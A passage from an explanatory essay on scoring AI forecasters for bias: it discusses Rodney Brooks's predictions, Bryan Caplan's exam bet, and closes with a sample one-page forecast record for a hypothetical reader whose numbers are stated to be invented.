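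Many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easy to check but also easy to get right. A sceptic who said that ten technologies would not arrive before 2100 could keep a perfect record for decades without knowing anything about them. Such a prediction can fail only if the technology comes early, just as an enthusiast's "by 2030" can fail only if it comes late. A forecaster therefore has to give both an earliest and a latest date before anyone can test for bias in both directions.

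Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning, the method behind most recent systems, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted this prediction as correct because of the wave of large language models, though he pointed out that the key research paper had appeared in 2017, before his prediction. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict scorer could mark the prediction wrong.

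Brooks's date for one kind of driverless taxi looks too late. He predicted that no driverless service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its driverless service in San Francisco to the general public in 2024. Brooks could argue that its cars don't stop everywhere and that remote staff sometimes advise them. Those are fair points about the technology, but they resemble Kurzweil's defence of his prediction about portable computers without keyboards, and anyone who accepts one of these generous readings should accept both.

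The economist Bryan Caplan is a comparable case, with a long record of winning public bets, often against people who expected dramatic change. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet Barnett in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. One exam couldn't settle the bet, but the result suggested that his rule of betting against dramatic change had served him badly on this question.

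Nora should therefore not trust a forecaster more just for being cautious. She can score a sceptic's past dates the same way she scored the enthusiasts', and move his next forecast earlier if those dates tended to be too late.

### A record to keep

All these checks depend on knowing what Nora believed before the evidence arrived. Memory is unreliable for this, so she needs a written record, which can fit on one page. Her entries for January 2027, like her other numbers, are invented for this example.

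| Item | Nora's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Estimate | Median January 2039; two-thirds chance between 2033 and 2050; 27% by January 2035 |
| Reasons | A starting median of 20 years, then one enthusiast's "four years", corrected to eight |
| Weakest assumption | That his evidence doesn't overlap with mine; if it does, my median should be about 2041 |
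| Best case against me | Written by someone who expects HLMI after 2070, in words she accepts |
| What would change it | If a system completes a month-long research project alone in 2027, 43% by January 2035; if none does, 18% |
| Already counted | AI progress up to spring 2026 |
| Next review | January 2028, or sooner if a system passes the test |

At the review she should leave this page as it is and write the new estimate underneath, with the reason for any change.
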